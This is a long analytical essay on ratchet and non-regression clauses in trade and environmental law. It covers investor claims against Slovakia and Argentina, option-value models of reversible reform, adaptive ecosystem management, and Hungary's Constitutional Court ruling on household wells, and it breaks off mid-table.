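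Adlung and Mamdouh conclude that political will matters more than whether a schedule uses a positive or a negative list, and individual agreements support this. The positive-list agreement between South Korea and Singapore went beyond GATS in 62.0% of market-access commitments, while the negative-list agreement between Mexico and Nicaragua did so in 0.6%. Moldova used a positive list when it joined the WTO and still made commitments in 147 of about 155 service categories, compared with 110 for the United States.

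Their evidence on that point is good, but it concerns the moment of signing, whereas a ratchet constrains governments later, after the political will has changed. They also observe that negotiators could attach a ratchet to a positive list, so a country cannot avoid the problem just by choosing that older format.

Adlung and Mamdouh concede that a negative list may commit a country to more than it intended, because services fall under many ministries and some may not realise that a trade negotiation affects them. They cite research in which close to 20% of the entries in GATS schedules did not fully follow the rules for writing them. They do not regard unintended commitments as a compelling reason to prefer one kind of list, but mistakes are harder to correct on a negative list. If a ministry forgets to reserve a service there, the country has to ask its treaty partners for the freedom back,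 and they may want something in return. A country can open a service that was left off a positive list whenever it wants.

### Compensation is a separate cost

Even if the city in the earlier example had an Annex II reservation and lawfully restored its monopoly, the foreign firm could still demand payment for its plant. Under CETA, a state may expropriate an investment only for a public purpose, with due process, without discrimination and with compensation at fair market value. If the plant was worth €130 million just before the council acted, the city would owe €130 million whether it had a reservation in Annex I, in Annex II or not at all.

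Using waste management as an example, Sinclair told Canadian parliamentarians that if a new government reversed a privatisation and displaced a European investor, the investor could bring a claim "even if we had a reservation in that area" (testimony on openparliament.ca). CETA allows no reservations against its rules on expropriation and on fair and equitable treatment. Those rules did not take effect when the agreement began to apply provisionally in 2017, because they needed ratification by every EU member state.

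A ratchet on market access forbids a new monopoly, and under CETA only the other side's government can enforce the ban. The expropriation rule allows the monopoly if the government compensates the investor, who can bring a claim directly. Sinclair considers investor claims by far the more pressing threat, partly because governments hesitate to attack practices that they also use at home. Puccio and colleagues note that the national laws of Western democracies generally require compensation for expropriation, so a government would owe some of this money even without a treaty. The treaty adds to the cost where it entitles investors to more than domestic law does, or where an international tribunal awards more than a national court would.

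Critics often cite Slovakia and Argentina as countries that paid for reversing a privatisation. Slovakia opened health insurance to private companies in 2004, and the Dutch insurer Eureko, later renamed Achmea, entered the market. After a change of government, a 2007 law barred health insurers from distributing profits to shareholders. Achmea brought a claim under the 1991 investment treaty between the Netherlands and Czechoslovakia. In December 2012 a tribunal held that Slovakia had breached the treaty's promises of fair and equitable treatment and free transfer of payments, and awarded Achmea €22.1 million.

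In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the treaty's arbitration clause was incompatible with EU law. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which had jurisdiction because the arbitration was seated in Frankfurt, then set aside Achmea's award. Slovakia's Constitutional Court had already struck down the ban on distributing profits in 2011, so the domestic constitution limited the reversal more than the treaty did.

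Argentina's case was much more expensive. In 1993 it gave a consortium led by the French company Suez a thirty-year concession for water and sewerage in Buenos Aires. During the economic crisis of 2001 and 2002, the government ended the peso's link to the dollar and froze water charges. It cancelled the concession in 2006 and gave the service to a new state company. The foreign shareholders brought claims under Argentina's investment treaties with France, Spain and the United Kingdom, alleging expropriation and unfair treatment.

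In 2010 the tribunal rejected the expropriation claim but found that Argentina had treated the investors unfairly by refusing to adjust the charges and pressing them to renegotiate. In 2015 it awarded them about $405 million, and an attempt to annul the award failed in 2017. Argentina therefore paid mainly for how it had treated the company before the return to public ownership. A government that had raised charges as the concession required and then bought the company out might have faced a much smaller claim or none.

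Neither dispute depended on a ratchet clause. The treaties were ordinary investment treaties without lists of reserved services, so a better reservation would not have helped Slovakia or Argentina. The two cases are fair evidence that investor protection can make it costly to reverse a privatisation, but they do little to support the case against ratchet clauses, since removing every ratchet from every trade agreement would not have affected either claim.

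### Do treaties deter governments that nobody has sued?

The European Commission has defended its approach to public services as "20 years of protection that works". Krajewski concedes that, by 2016, nobody had brought a formal dispute over public services under GATS or a similar EU trade agreement, but he gives two reasons for not relying on that record. The early commitments went no further than the openness that already existed in the early 1990s, so they ruled out little that governments were doing. The EU's later agreements were with countries such as Mexico, Chile and South Korea, which had few companies hoping to run European hospitals or waterworks.

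A record of disputes would not show a chilling effect. According to Sinclair, central offices such as Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat routinely check proposed regulations against trade and investment commitments. A proposal that fails the check may never become public. But the check may only lead officials to redraft a discriminatory rule so that it achieves the same purpose lawfully, which would be a benefit of the treaty. A count of abandoned proposals would not distinguish between these two outcomes.

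Legal challenges to Australia's tobacco rules helped delay a similar law in New Zealand, although no ratchet was involved. After Australia required plain packaging for cigarettes, Philip Morris brought a claim under Australia's investment treaty with Hong Kong, and several countries complained to the WTO. New Zealand's government announced in 2013 that it would adopt the same policy but would wait for the outcome of these cases. A tribunal dismissed the Philip Morris claim in December 2015, and New Zealand's parliament passed its law the following September.

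Slovakia was less cautious, and in 2012, with Achmea's first claim still pending, it announced a plan to replace the private health insurers with a single public one. Achmea asked a second tribunal to prevent this, but in 2014 the tribunal held that it had no jurisdiction. Slovakia never created the single insurer, but the treaty may have made little difference, because the government would have had to find the money to buy out the private companies even without it.

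These episodes show that investor claims sometimes delay a policy, but they provide very little evidence about ratchets. To measure a ratchet's own deterrent effect, a researcher would need to compare similar services under different reservations, before and after the agreement took effect. Drinking water and sewage would be a fairly close match in some countries, because the same councils often run both. If councils treated the two alike before the treaty, but afterwards began to take back waterworks while leaving sewage works privatised, the ratchet would be a plausible cause. In CETA, the public-utilities clause would blur even this comparison because it offers some protection to both services.

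## Do ratchets discourage governments from experimenting?

A government that can undo a reform risks less by trying it. Economists use the term "option value" for the value of being able to stop a trial. A ratchet removes this option for any reform in the direction it protects, so a government may refuse a reform that it would otherwise have been willing to try for a year.

Suppose a reform would last ten years. It has a 40% chance of working, which would gain the country 10 a year, and a 60% chance of failing, which would cost it 10 a year. Nobody can tell which until the reform has run for one year. If the government can then repeal a failure, the reform is worth on average

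0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 10 = 40 − 6 = 34.

If a ratchet forbids repeal, a failure goes on costing 10 a year for the whole decade, and the reform is worth

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40 − 60 = −20.

A sensible government tries the reform in the first case but not in the second, although the reform and the odds are the same. The option to stop is worth the difference, 54.

If a reform's chance of success is p, its expected value is 110p − 10 when it is reversible and 200p − 100 when it is locked in. The reversible reform has a positive expected value once p exceeds 1 in 11, and the locked one only once p exceeds 1 in 2. A reform with a chance of success between those figures is therefore worth trying only if the government can reverse it. When a ratchet stops such a trial, the country also loses what other governments could have learned from it.

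An absolute ratchet is a greater obstacle to trials of looser rules, because it forbids them outright. A regulator who suspects that an expensive inspection does no good could otherwise suspend it in a few districts for a year and compare the accident rates. Under the ratchet, the inspections have to continue, and nobody learns whether they prevent accidents.

The example assumes that the country learns quickly. If discovering a failure took seven years, even the reversible reform would be worth 40 − 42 = −2, and the government would refuse it with or without a ratchet. Ratchets therefore do most to discourage trials that would have shown early on whether a reform works.

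The example also assumes an absolute ratchet. Under a qualified one, the government has some chance q of getting permission to repeal a failure after the first year, and the reform is worth −20 + 54q, which is positive once q exceeds about 37%. But the government must decide whether to start using its own estimate of q. If it cannot predict how a court or tribunal will treat its reasons, it may assume a low q and drop the idea, even if most such repeals would have been allowed.

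### When a lock is worth having

The power to stop a bad reform is also the power to stop a good one. A new government may repeal a working policy because its rivals introduced it, or because the losers are better organised than the winners. Let r be the probability that this happens to a successful reform after its first year. The reversible reform is then worth

110p − 10 − 90pr,

while the locked reform is still worth 200p − 100. At a 90% chance of success, these come to 89 − 81r and 80, so locking the reform in is better once r exceeds about 11%. In general, locking wins when r is greater than (1 − p)/p.

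| Chance of success | Value if reversible and never wrongly repealed | Value if locked | Risk of wrongful repeal above which locking wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | −80 | Never |
| 40% | 34 | −20 | Never |
| 60% | 56 | 20 | 67% |
| 75% | 72.5 | 50 | 33% |
| 90% | 89 | 80 | 11% |

At 40%, locking in the reform is a worse choice than a trial, even if a successor is certain to repeal it whenever it succeeds. The trial would then be worth −2, so the government would do better not to attempt the reform at all. A ratchet is therefore a reasonable way to protect a policy that has already worked, or one with a long record in similar countries, but a poor way to introduce a policy that nobody has tried.

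People who propose a lock are seldom neutral about p and r. A government usually thinks well of its own reforms and badly of its opponents, and both beliefs make a lock look more attractive than it is. It may even rush through an untested reform because the ratchet will bind its successor. Ratchets can therefore discourage good experiments but also encourage some bad ones, depending on whether the government fears its own mistakes more than the next government's.

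### Models of reform under uncertainty

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher modelled a planner deciding how much of a wild area to develop now and how much to leave until later. The planner will learn more about the benefits in the meantime but can never restore developed land. Arrow and Fisher showed that the planner should develop less at first than the average forecast would justify, even if the planner has no particular dislike of risk. Supporters of non-regression rules can fairly use this argument for caution, but in the model the cautious choice is valuable because the planner can still change it later. An absolute ratchet removes that freedom, so a planner who is unsure whether a marsh matters may hesitate to protect it at all.

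Dewatripont and Roland (1995), in *The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty*, modelled a government that, unlike a single planner, needs political support. They had Eastern Europe after communism in mind. The government chooses how fast to reform and in what order, without knowing how the reforms will affect the country or particular people. They found that a gradual package may be easier to start than a "big bang", and that the best order is one in which early reforms create supporters for later ones.

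Voters can be more willing to try a reform if it can be reversed. Suppose that legalising private shops is equally likely to leave voters 5 better off or 5 worse off. To keep any gain, the country must also close loss-making state factories, which costs voters 3. If the government offers both reforms as a single permanent package, voters expect to lose 3 on average and reject it. If it starts with the shops and promises to restore the old system should they fail, voters have an even chance of ending up 2 ahead or back where they began, apart from the cost of the trial. They will probably agree to this, but a ratchet on the first step would make them less willing, because they would have a one-in-two chance of being stuck with a loss of 5.

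Roland (2003), in *Transition*, makes the same point as part of a wider criticism of the advice that Western economists gave to former communist countries. Many advisers wanted governments to use the short period of goodwill after the collapse to push reforms through and make them irreversible, because they feared that people who profited from a half-finished reform would block the rest. Roland replies that nobody knew how such large changes would turn out, so making them irreversible could trap a whole country in a bad result. China, which reformed by trial and adjustment, grew for two decades while Russia's economy kept declining. The two countries differed in so many other ways that this comparison alone is weak evidence about reversibility, and Roland admits that comparing the early form of one view with the mature form of the other may look biased.

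Dewatripont and Roland also found that a reversible start can make a reform more durable. Investors facing a big-bang reform may wait to see whether it survives, and if they all wait, little stops a later government from undoing it. In the 1993 version of their paper, they argued that gradual reform can attract more early investment, which makes later reversal less likely. People who have built shops and factories under the new rules have a reason to defend those rules. A government that wants a lasting reform therefore has some alternative to a legal lock, but this protection takes time to form and works only if enough people gain from the reform.

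The analysis changes again when a reform is good for some voters and bad for others. Strulovici's *Learning While Voting* (2009) models a group that repeatedly chooses by majority vote between a safe policy, which gives everyone the same benefit, and a reform that gives some people a larger benefit and others none. At first nobody knows who will gain. While the reform runs, the winners learn one at a time that they benefit, and those who have not yet gained become steadily more pessimistic.

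Each voter in this model faces two risks that a single planner does not. In the "loser trap", as Strulovici calls it, the voter loses from the reform but the winners become a majority and keep it for ever. In "winner frustration", the voter gains from the reform but a majority who are still unsure about it end it. Both risks make the group less willing to experiment than any member would be if deciding alone.

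The effect can be very large. Suppose a winner gets twice the safe payoff and learning is almost instant. A single decision maker would try the reform however small its chance of success. Strulovici's formula implies that a group of 101 voters would refuse unless each had at least a 49% chance of gaining. As the group grows, its members come to behave as if the trial had no option value.

This weakens the case against ratchets in one respect. When a reform helps some people and hurts others, each voter in a large electorate has so little control over whether it continues that a legal ban on repeal adds little to the fear of being stuck with it. The simple calculation works much better when voters are unsure whether a policy will work for the country as a whole, since they will then largely agree on whether to stop it. A ratchet is therefore more likely to deter a trial of a new way of running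 hospitals, which may fail, than a trade reform that everyone expects to help some regions and hurt others.

Strulovici's results on commitment match both parts of the arithmetic above. Requiring the group to choose one policy for all time "entirely annihilates the value of experimentation", so voters accept the reform only if its average payoff beats the safe one. In one numerical example in the paper, where a winner gets ten times the safe payoff, a single decision maker would try the reform at a 1% chance of success, but would need a 10% chance if the choice were permanent.

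But a lock can also help when the group is optimistic. Suppose that 52% of a very large population will gain from the reform and a winner again gets twice the safe payoff, so that the reform is 4% better on average. Unsure voters become less hopeful as time passes without good news. By the time 4% of the population know that they have gained, the other 96% think their own chances have fallen to one in two, and they vote to stop. Given the odds at the start, everyone would have had a higher expected payoff if the group had committed to the reform. Ordinary impatience can therefore cause wrongful repeal even without a hostile successor.

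In the model, the best voting rule lies between free repeal and a permanent lock. The reform needs few votes to continue at first and more over time, on a schedule fixed at the start. This protects the reform while the evidence is coming in, then lets it continue only if a growing number of people turn out to benefit. A ratchet gives the same early protection but never makes the reform's survival depend on the evidence. A pilot scheme with a fixed review date is closer to the best rule. The schedule has to be binding, because Strulovici also shows that the result can be inefficient if voters may change the rule along the way.

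The conclusion depends on how voters learn about a reform's effects. If a reform seems harmless until it causes an occasional disaster, a majority that has escaped so far may ignore the victims and continue for too long. A lock would then make the mistake worse. Real people may also behave differently from the voters in the model. In *Collective experimentation*, a laboratory study, groups under simple majority rule did better than groups that could not vote in the middle of a trial, although in theory they should have done worse.

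### Opening a market without promising to keep it open

Governments often open their services markets further than they promise to. Adlung and Mamdouh cite a 2011 estimate that the commitments of World Trade Organization members were about 2.3 times as restrictive as the policies they applied. At that ratio, a country whose barriers scored 20 on an index could raise them to 46 without breaking its commitments. The offers that members made in the Doha Round, the trade talks launched in 2001, would have reduced the ratio to 1.9, closing less than a third of the gap. The estimate is fifteen years old and policies have changed since, so it is better evidence that a gap exists than of how large the gap is now.

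Option value is one explanation for this gap. A GATS member without a ratchet in its schedule can open a market and later reverse the reform, as long as the market stays at least as open as it promised. In the example at the start of this section, a government would open the market because a reversible reform is worth 34, but would refuse to promise to keep it open because a locked-in reform is worth −20. Its actual policy would then be more open than its commitments, which is the kind of gap the estimate found.

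However, governments had other reasons to promise little. According to Adlung and Mamdouh, the negotiators who created GATS put most of their effort into the new rules and had little left for liberalisation. In the Doha Round, services then had to wait for deals on agriculture and manufactured goods. At a meeting in July 2008, several of about thirty ministers said they were willing to close the gap in a number of sectors, but the whole round stalled soon afterwards in a dispute over farm imports. A negotiator may also hold back a promise that has no drawback for their government, to trade it for something later. And in financial services, where talks continued until 1997, most participants brought their promises into line with their actual policies. The gap therefore shows that governments see a real disadvantage in making promises, but not how much of that disadvantage comes from losing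 the freedom to reverse their policies.

Under GATS, a government can open a market without promising to keep it open. A ratchet clause removes that option by binding the government to any opening it makes. A government that is unsure about a reform may well decide not to try it, even if it would have done so without the commitment.

This makes the gap between promises and policies a misleading measure of success. The country in the example promised to allow 30% foreign ownership but allowed 40% in practice. A ratchet would eliminate the gap if it made the 40% permanent, but also if the country foresaw this and never moved from 30%. An economist who looked only at the gap would count both outcomes as progress, although in the second the country is less open than it would have been without the clause.

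The second outcome is more common when governments are less sure about a reform. A government that is confident about a reform loses nothing by binding itself, and one that has reserved the industry in an annex can experiment freely. The danger is greatest when the reform is new, the industry has no reservation and a trading partner is likely to complain about a reversal. Treaty drafters seem to be aware of this danger. Adlung and Mamdouh note that even standstill clauses normally come with reservations for some existing measures, such as trial measures, and that a ratchet might need reservations too.

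The difference between promises and policies also matters for a warning attributed to New Zealand and Canada. Mitchell and Munro report that both countries feared a non-regression clause would lead to lower standards in domestic law. The original record, in the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Substantive Session of the Ad Hoc Open Ended Working Group* (2019), is narrower. At talks in Nairobi on a proposed Global Pact for the Environment, Canada asked whether writing the non-regression principle into a treaty would lead states to accept weaker obligations to keep flexibility in later negotiations. New Zealand only supported reservations about the principle.

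Canada's question was therefore about what states would promise, and a state can promise little in a treaty while protecting a great deal at home. If Canada was right, a non-regression clause could produce modest treaties without increasing pollution. But the clause under discussion would also have applied to domestic laws, where a cautious government could keep its flexibility only by legislating less. Both countries also told the meeting that existing environmental agreements should keep their force. They evidently thought a state could intend not to weaken environmental protection and still have good reason to avoid a rule against doing so.

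### How much evidence is there?

There is very little direct evidence that ratchets prevent policy trials. Canada only asked a question, the WTO figures come from a system without ratchets, and the known cases in which a treaty delayed a policy, such as New Zealand's tobacco law, involved investor claims.

The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership will allow a better test, because its delayed investment ratchet starts to bind the first members in January 2027, while five of the fifteen countries stay exempt. A researcher could record, for each industry, when members relax restrictions on foreign investors and when they later restore them. If ratchets discourage trials, the covered countries should relax fewer restrictions from 2027, while the exempt countries continue as before. Some covered governments might also cancel recent trials shortly before the ratchet starts, because they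 won't be able to make their rules more restrictive than they are on that date.

The comparison would be imperfect because the exempt countries are poorer on average and their policies might have diverged anyway. Separating reforms that other countries had already tested from new ones would help, because the theory predicts a much larger effect on the new ones. Interviews with officials could reveal proposals that never reached a minister, though officials may not remember or admit why they dropped them.

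The closest evidence so far comes from laboratory experiments. Gallier and Sturm (2021), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, had people play a game in which each player decides how much to pay into a common pot that benefits everyone. In some versions, players could not pay less than they had in the previous round; in others, they had to pay more. Under these rules, players paid less at first, since a generous first payment would have raised their own minimum for the rest of the game. Payments then rose from round to round, but not by enough to make up for the low start.

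This is good evidence that people are more cautious about making commitments they cannot reverse. But the players feared that others would take advantage of them, while a government trying a new policy fears that the policy will not work. The game is therefore a much better guide to climate pledges, where each country worries that others will do less, than to a country deciding on its own whether to let foreign firms run its sewage works.

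Later experiments have tested the Paris Agreement's rule that pledges may not fall. Alt, Kesternich and colleagues (2023), in *Collective Minimum Contributions to Counteract the Ratchet Effect*, found that the rule was "detrimental" and tried adding a minimum payment for the whole group. In the working-paper version, they report that a binding minimum improved the results but a voluntary one did not, because even cooperative players cut their payments when they saw others fall short. Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm (2024), in *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not*, combined experiments with simulations and found that negotiating more often helped, probably because players can soon reconsider a generous short-term promise if nobody else follows.

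## Can environmental law adapt if protection may never fall?

Ecologists who manage forests, rivers and fisheries often treat their policies as experiments. They act, measure the results and revise the policy, a method they call adaptive management. Karkkainen (2003), in *Adaptive Ecosystem Management and Regulatory Penalty Defaults*, traces the idea to ecologist C.S. Holling. In 1978 Holling objected to assessments that tried to predict every environmental effect of a project before it began, and proposed testing the predictions while the project ran. Paloniitty, in *Law, Ecology, and the Management of Complex Systems*, writes that the EU later adopted adaptive management as the scientific basis of its main water law, the Water Framework Directive.

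Biber (2013), in *Adaptive Management and the Future of Environmental Law*, gives the example of a forest manager who does not know whether removing dead timber after a fire helps the trees grow back. The manager removes it at five burnt sites, leaves it at five others and compares the regrowth. In a cheaper version, managers apply one policy everywhere, predict its results from a model and change the policy if the predictions are wrong. They learn less this way because they cannot tell whether the policy or the weather caused the results.

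If the law already protected dead timber, an absolute ratchet would forbid the experiment, because removing the timber at even five sites would reduce that protection.

### When warming moves the target

Many environmental laws assume that nature varies within fixed limits, so that a river's past is a fair guide to its future. Scientists call this assumption stationarity. Craig (2010), in *"Stationarity Is Dead" — Long Live Transformation*, argues that climate change has made it false, and that laws aimed at preserving or restoring past conditions are no longer suitable. For example, milder winters let the mountain pine beetle spread through western Canada, where it destroyed thirteen million hectares of pine between 1997 and 2007. If the law had forbidden any fall in the area of living pine, the government would have broken it even by banning all logging.

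Craig's main example is the trout in Montana's streams, which begin to die when the water reaches 78°F (about 26°C). Warmer spring weather melts the snow earlier, so the streams run lower and slower in summer and heat up more. The US Clean Water Act forbids states to let the existing uses of their waters degrade, and supporting trout is one of those uses. If the streams become too warm, Montana will violate the Act and have to draw up a plan limiting what enters them. Craig calls this "sheer waste", because no limit on discharges or runoff could bring the temperature back down.

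Let the summer temperature of a stream be

T = s + w + p,

where s is the temperature in the old climate, w is the warming since then and p is the heat that local polluters add. With invented figures of 75, 4 and 1, the stream reaches 80°F. Removing all the pollution brings it down only to 79°F, which is still too warm for trout. A law that sets a limit on T therefore asks the state for something it cannot deliver, while a law that sets a limit on p does not.

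Craig's remedy, "principled flexibility", would let regulators depart from a target that climate change had made unattainable, but only if they first proved that warming was the main cause and that the normal legal tools could not achieve compliance. Strict rules, including the existing bans on weakening pollution permits, would continue to apply to everything people can still control. Craig wants to keep these rules partly because less polluted ecosystems cope better with heat.

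The proposal depends on what counts as beyond control. Craig considers discharges and runoff, but also says the streams heat up because they carry too little water in summer, and Montana's farmers draw on the same streams for irrigation. Leaving more water in them might save some trout, but it would hurt a farm industry worth $2.4 billion a year, compared with $300 million for recreational fishing. A state that wanted an exemption would have good reason to say it could not protect the trout, even if it had chosen to protect irrigation instead.

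### When one kind of protection harms another

Warming also makes conflicts between environmental aims more common. A wind farm reduces emissions but may take up heath where rare birds nest. Moving a sea wall inland creates salt marsh, which absorbs storm waves, but floods the freshwater marsh behind the old wall. If the law has a separate ratchet for each aim, a government can approve neither project, even if warming and rising seas threaten the birds and the freshwater marsh more than the projects do.

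A simple model shows how much this could rule out. Suppose that each proposal affects k environmental aims, and is as likely to help as to harm each one, by similar amounts. Half of all proposals then improve the total, but only (1/2)ᵏ improve every aim. Of the proposals that would improve the total, the share that gets past a ratchet on every aim is

(1/2)ᵏ ÷ 1/2 = (1/2)ᵏ⁻¹,

or one half with two aims and one in sixteen with five. Real developers can redesign a project or restore habitat elsewhere, so the true losses are probably smaller. There is also a good reason to keep the aims apart. Adding them up requires an exchange rate between heath and carbon, and whoever sets that rate can make almost any loss look worthwhile.

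In the Florida Everglades, for example, managers wanted to experiment with water flows to restore the wetland as a whole. Biber cites researchers who found that rules protecting water quality and an endangered species hindered these experiments.

In California, protecting species has competed with supplying water to people. The US Endangered Species Act bars federal agencies from actions that would jeopardise a listed species, so it sets a fixed minimum of protection. In May 2007 a federal court found that the wildlife agency had ignored climate change when it assessed how two large water projects affected the Delta smelt, a small fish found only in the Sacramento–San Joaquin Delta. State officials shut off the pumps, then restarted them at a much lower rate. By the summer of 2009 southern California was receiving 40% of the water its users expected, which Craig attributes to both drought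 and the needs of protected species. That June, another agency concluded that the projects were likely to jeopardise five more species.

Those figures do not separate the effects of the drought from those of the law, but the two combine because a fixed minimum for one use makes the other uses absorb the whole loss. If a river carries 100 units of water and the fish need 30, people can take 70. If the flow drops to 70 and the fish still need 30, people can take only 40, so a 30% fall in the river's flow cuts their supply by 43%.

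### Why environmental law should not go back

Prieur argues that environmental treaties and statutes are meant to reduce pollution and conserve nature, so a measure that does the opposite contradicts them. Environmental protection has also become a human right in many constitutions, and steady progress is expected under human rights law. Prieur thinks governments still face pressure to weaken protection, because politicians want simpler laws, economic crises bring calls for fewer obligations, and standards have become so complex that non-specialists lose patience with them.

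These are good reasons to distrust a government that wants to loosen a rule. But the argument from purpose is weaker than Prieur suggests, because a treaty can aim at cleaner rivers even if some existing river rules don't help to clean them. Prieur partly accepts this, denies wanting to "freeze" the law, and proposes that the impact study for each new bill include a chapter using indicators of the state of the environment to show that protection will not fall. However, Prieur's examples of permitted loosening, such as when a species has recovered or a pollutant proves harmless, involve problems that have gone away, while the case of Montana's trout would require an exception for a problem that nobody can solve.

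Bryner's *Never Look Back* allows more flexibility. Writing after the covid-19 pandemic, Bryner feared that governments would cut environmental rules to speed up economic recovery, harming the people most exposed to pollution. Bryner would still let a government relax a rule when there is "a clear justification". Montana could probably meet that standard by showing that no available measure would keep the streams cool enough.

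Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks adaptive management is useful but not worth rewriting environmental law for. Managers often cannot run the experiments it depends on. The Everglades is a single connected system, so they cannot treat half of it and leave the other half alone for comparison. In the 1980s, officials had to decide whether to take the few surviving California condors into captivity, and waiting for better information could have meant losing the species.

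Flexibility also has drawbacks. Developers cannot plan if the rules may change, and agencies have to spend time and money on each new decision. Every revision is another chance to lobby, and Biber expects industries to make better use of it than the public, because the costs of environmental rules fall on a few firms while the benefits are spread across many people. People also get used to a damaged environment and accept a little more damage each time, which a fixed standard can prevent.

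Biber draws some evidence for this from fisheries. When scientists offer a range of estimates for a fish stock, policymakers tend to choose the one that permits the most fishing. According to the fisheries scientists Biber cites, scientists and officials kept taking the most optimistic view of Canada's Atlantic cod until the stock had clearly collapsed.

Holly Doremus, another American law professor, warned in 2001 that adaptive management might become "just another smokescreen" for agencies that evade their responsibilities. Karkkainen reports that she thought agencies give in too easily to pressure from the industries they regulate and overestimate how well their own flexible plans will work. The US Forest Service later came close to what she feared when it cited adaptive management in support of planning rules that would have dropped its duty to maintain minimum populations of certain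 wildlife and reduced environmental analysis, public participation and court review.

Even where managers learn something, they may not be free to act on it. In 1996 the operators of Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, began releasing experimental floods to see whether these would improve conditions downstream. Most researchers considered the floods a clear success, but major changes in how the dam runs took about fifteen years. Critics blame power and water interests, which could in effect veto changes and pointed to any remaining uncertainty. The Endangered Species Act and an act of Congress had helped force the operators to start the programme, so strict law was not the obstacle here.

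Karkkainen argues that a harsh rule can improve adaptation if it applies only when the parties fail to agree on something else. The Endangered Species Act forbids harming a listed animal, but a landowner can get a permit for some harm if the agency approves a plan to conserve the animal's habitat. Because the alternative is a near-total ban, the landowner has a reason to share information and make a serious offer.

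### Hungary's household wells

In July 2018 Hungary's parliament voted to let the government exempt some wells from both permits and notification. The bill's explanatory note referred to household wells up to 80 metres deep. The president sent the act to the Constitutional Court before it took effect, and in August the Court blocked the relevant sections, with five of its fifteen judges dissenting.

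The Hungarian Constitutional Court's *Decision 13/2018 (IX. 4.)* (2018) applied a test that the Court had used since 1994. The state may reduce environmental protection only if another constitutional right or value makes this necessary, and only in proportion to that aim. The Court also held that the state must prove that a new rule is not a step back, and that a risk of harm is enough for a breach. Replacing permits with later inspections and fines is in itself a step back, because fines cannot remove pollution from an aquifer.

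The evidence of risk was strong. More than 95% of Hungary's drinking water comes from underground, and surface pollution can reach over half of the country's groundwater. The Hungarian Academy of Sciences told the Court that hundreds of thousands of illegal wells already existed, taking perhaps 100 million cubic metres of water a year. It expected further uncontrolled drilling to lower the water table by as much as half a metre or a metre in places. Badly built wells could also carry polluted shallow water into clean layers below.

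The interior minister replied that the change would spare citizens needless paperwork over wells that did negligible harm, and that supervision would improve. The Court did not accept cutting bureaucracy as a sufficient reason, and held that permits were the only legal way the state could guarantee groundwater protection.

Several dissenters thought the Court had protected a rule that was largely ignored in practice. Judge Szívós pointed out that as many as 90% of the wells were illegal and that the authorities had openly ignored this for years, so the real level of protection was already very low. Judge Juhász wanted to see the government's detailed rules first, since regular testing of water quality and quantity might have worked better than a single permit. Judge Varga worried about people without mains water, who depend on their own wells.

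In GNHRE's *Commentary on Strasbourg Principle no. 32 (iv)*, Katalin Sulyok, an adviser to Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, describes the Court's review as a test of how well legal guarantees work in reality. The wells decision only partly fits that description. The majority examined the physical dangers at length, but it found that allowing any wells without permits was a step back, without first comparing how the old and new systems actually performed.

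However, the act was a poor example of adaptation. It came without an impact study and would have ended the duty to tell the authorities where new wells were. Adaptive management depends on measurement, and a government that does not know how many wells exist cannot learn much from a falling water table. The decision therefore probably prevented some harm, though nobody can say how much, because an unknown number of people would have drilled illegally anyway.

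It also left room for a more careful reform. In a concurring opinion, Judge Czine suggested a "traffic light" map that would ban wells in red areas, require a permit in yellow ones and require only a notice in green ones. Parliament later adopted a looser scheme with some of the same features. Since January 2024, household wells in areas classed as risk-free have needed neither a permit nor a notice if they are at most 50 metres deep and stop above the first watertight layer, according to the Gyomaendrődi Közös Önkormányzati Hivatal's *Tájékoztatás háztartási kutak engedélyezési eljárásának változásáról*, a local council's notice to residents. According to the Nagykovácsi council's guide, *Öntöző- és háztartási kutak engedélyezésével, bejelentésével kapcsolatos útmutató*, 88% of the country is classed as risk-free and household use is limited to 500 cubic metres a year.

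The new depth limits address the Academy's fear about linking dirty and clean layers much better than the 80-metre plan did. But without a notice, no official will know whether a driller kept to them. The limit on use is also generous, since 200,000 wells each pumping 500 cubic metres a year would take 100 million cubic metres, as much as the Academy's estimate for all the illegal wells in 2018. The water act as it stood in January 2025 does give the state a partial substitute for a register, by allowing it to collect data on household wells through the census (Jogtár, *1995. évi LVII. törvény*, 2025).

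The other laws Sulyok lists as failing the Court's test were not attempts to adapt to a changing environment either. One would have allowed the sale of protected nature sites, another exempted a Formula 1 racetrack from noise limits, and a third reduced the authorities' power to restrict logging in private forests. These cases may not be typical, because Sulyok chose them to show the principle's strength, but they are the kind of backsliding Prieur had in mind.

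### A text, an instrument or an ecological result

Whether a ratchet prevents adaptation depends a great deal on what it freezes.

| What may not fall | Montana's streams | Hungary's wells |
|---|---|---|
| The text | Trout stay on the list of protected uses | The permit rule stays, even if most owners ignore it |
| The instrument | The state limits pollution, though this cannot cool the water enough | The state keeps permits, even if regular testing would work better |
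| The ecological result | Trout survive, which may be impossible | Groundwater stays as clean and plentiful as before, by any method |

Freezing the result works well for Hungary's groundwater, if somebody measures it, but badly for Montana's trout. Freezing the instrument works badly in Hungary because it preserves permits even if they fail to protect the water. For Montana, it is better to freeze the harm that people add (p in the earlier equation). The state could then never allow more heat or pollution into the streams, but a warming climate alone would not put it in breach. This is close to Craig's proposal and does not require giving up non-regression.

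Pecchioli (2024) is similarly optimistic and argues in *Preserving Environmental Safeguards in the Anthropocene* that broad legal principles adapt to new situations better and faster than detailed rules. The Hungarian test has some of this flexibility. Paperwork did not qualify as a constitutional value, but a wind farm on protected heath might pass the test if a court accepted a stable climate as one. A government cannot be sure that the project would pass, though, until the court has ruled.

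Better drafting cannot remove the whole conflict, because some experiments require deliberately reducing protection. Biber considers a proposal to allow logging along a few protected rivers to test whether it harms an endangered run of salmon. Under the Hungarian test, the state would have to show beforehand that the logging was safe, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. That requirement is sensible for a salmon run that might not recover. It is much harder to defend for a trial that puts little at risk and that managers could stop after a season, such as removing dead timber from five burnt sites.

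## What happens when a government tries to loosen a protected rule?

Governments seldom give up when a one-way rule is in their way. Four recent attempts to loosen protected rules, two of them in Britain, had different outcomes, largely because the rules differed in whom they bound and who could enforce them.

| | British planning bill | British nuclear reform | US appliance standards | EU deregulation |
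|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rule bound | The minister introducing the bill | The United Kingdom, by treaty | The Energy Secretary | The EU, by treaty |
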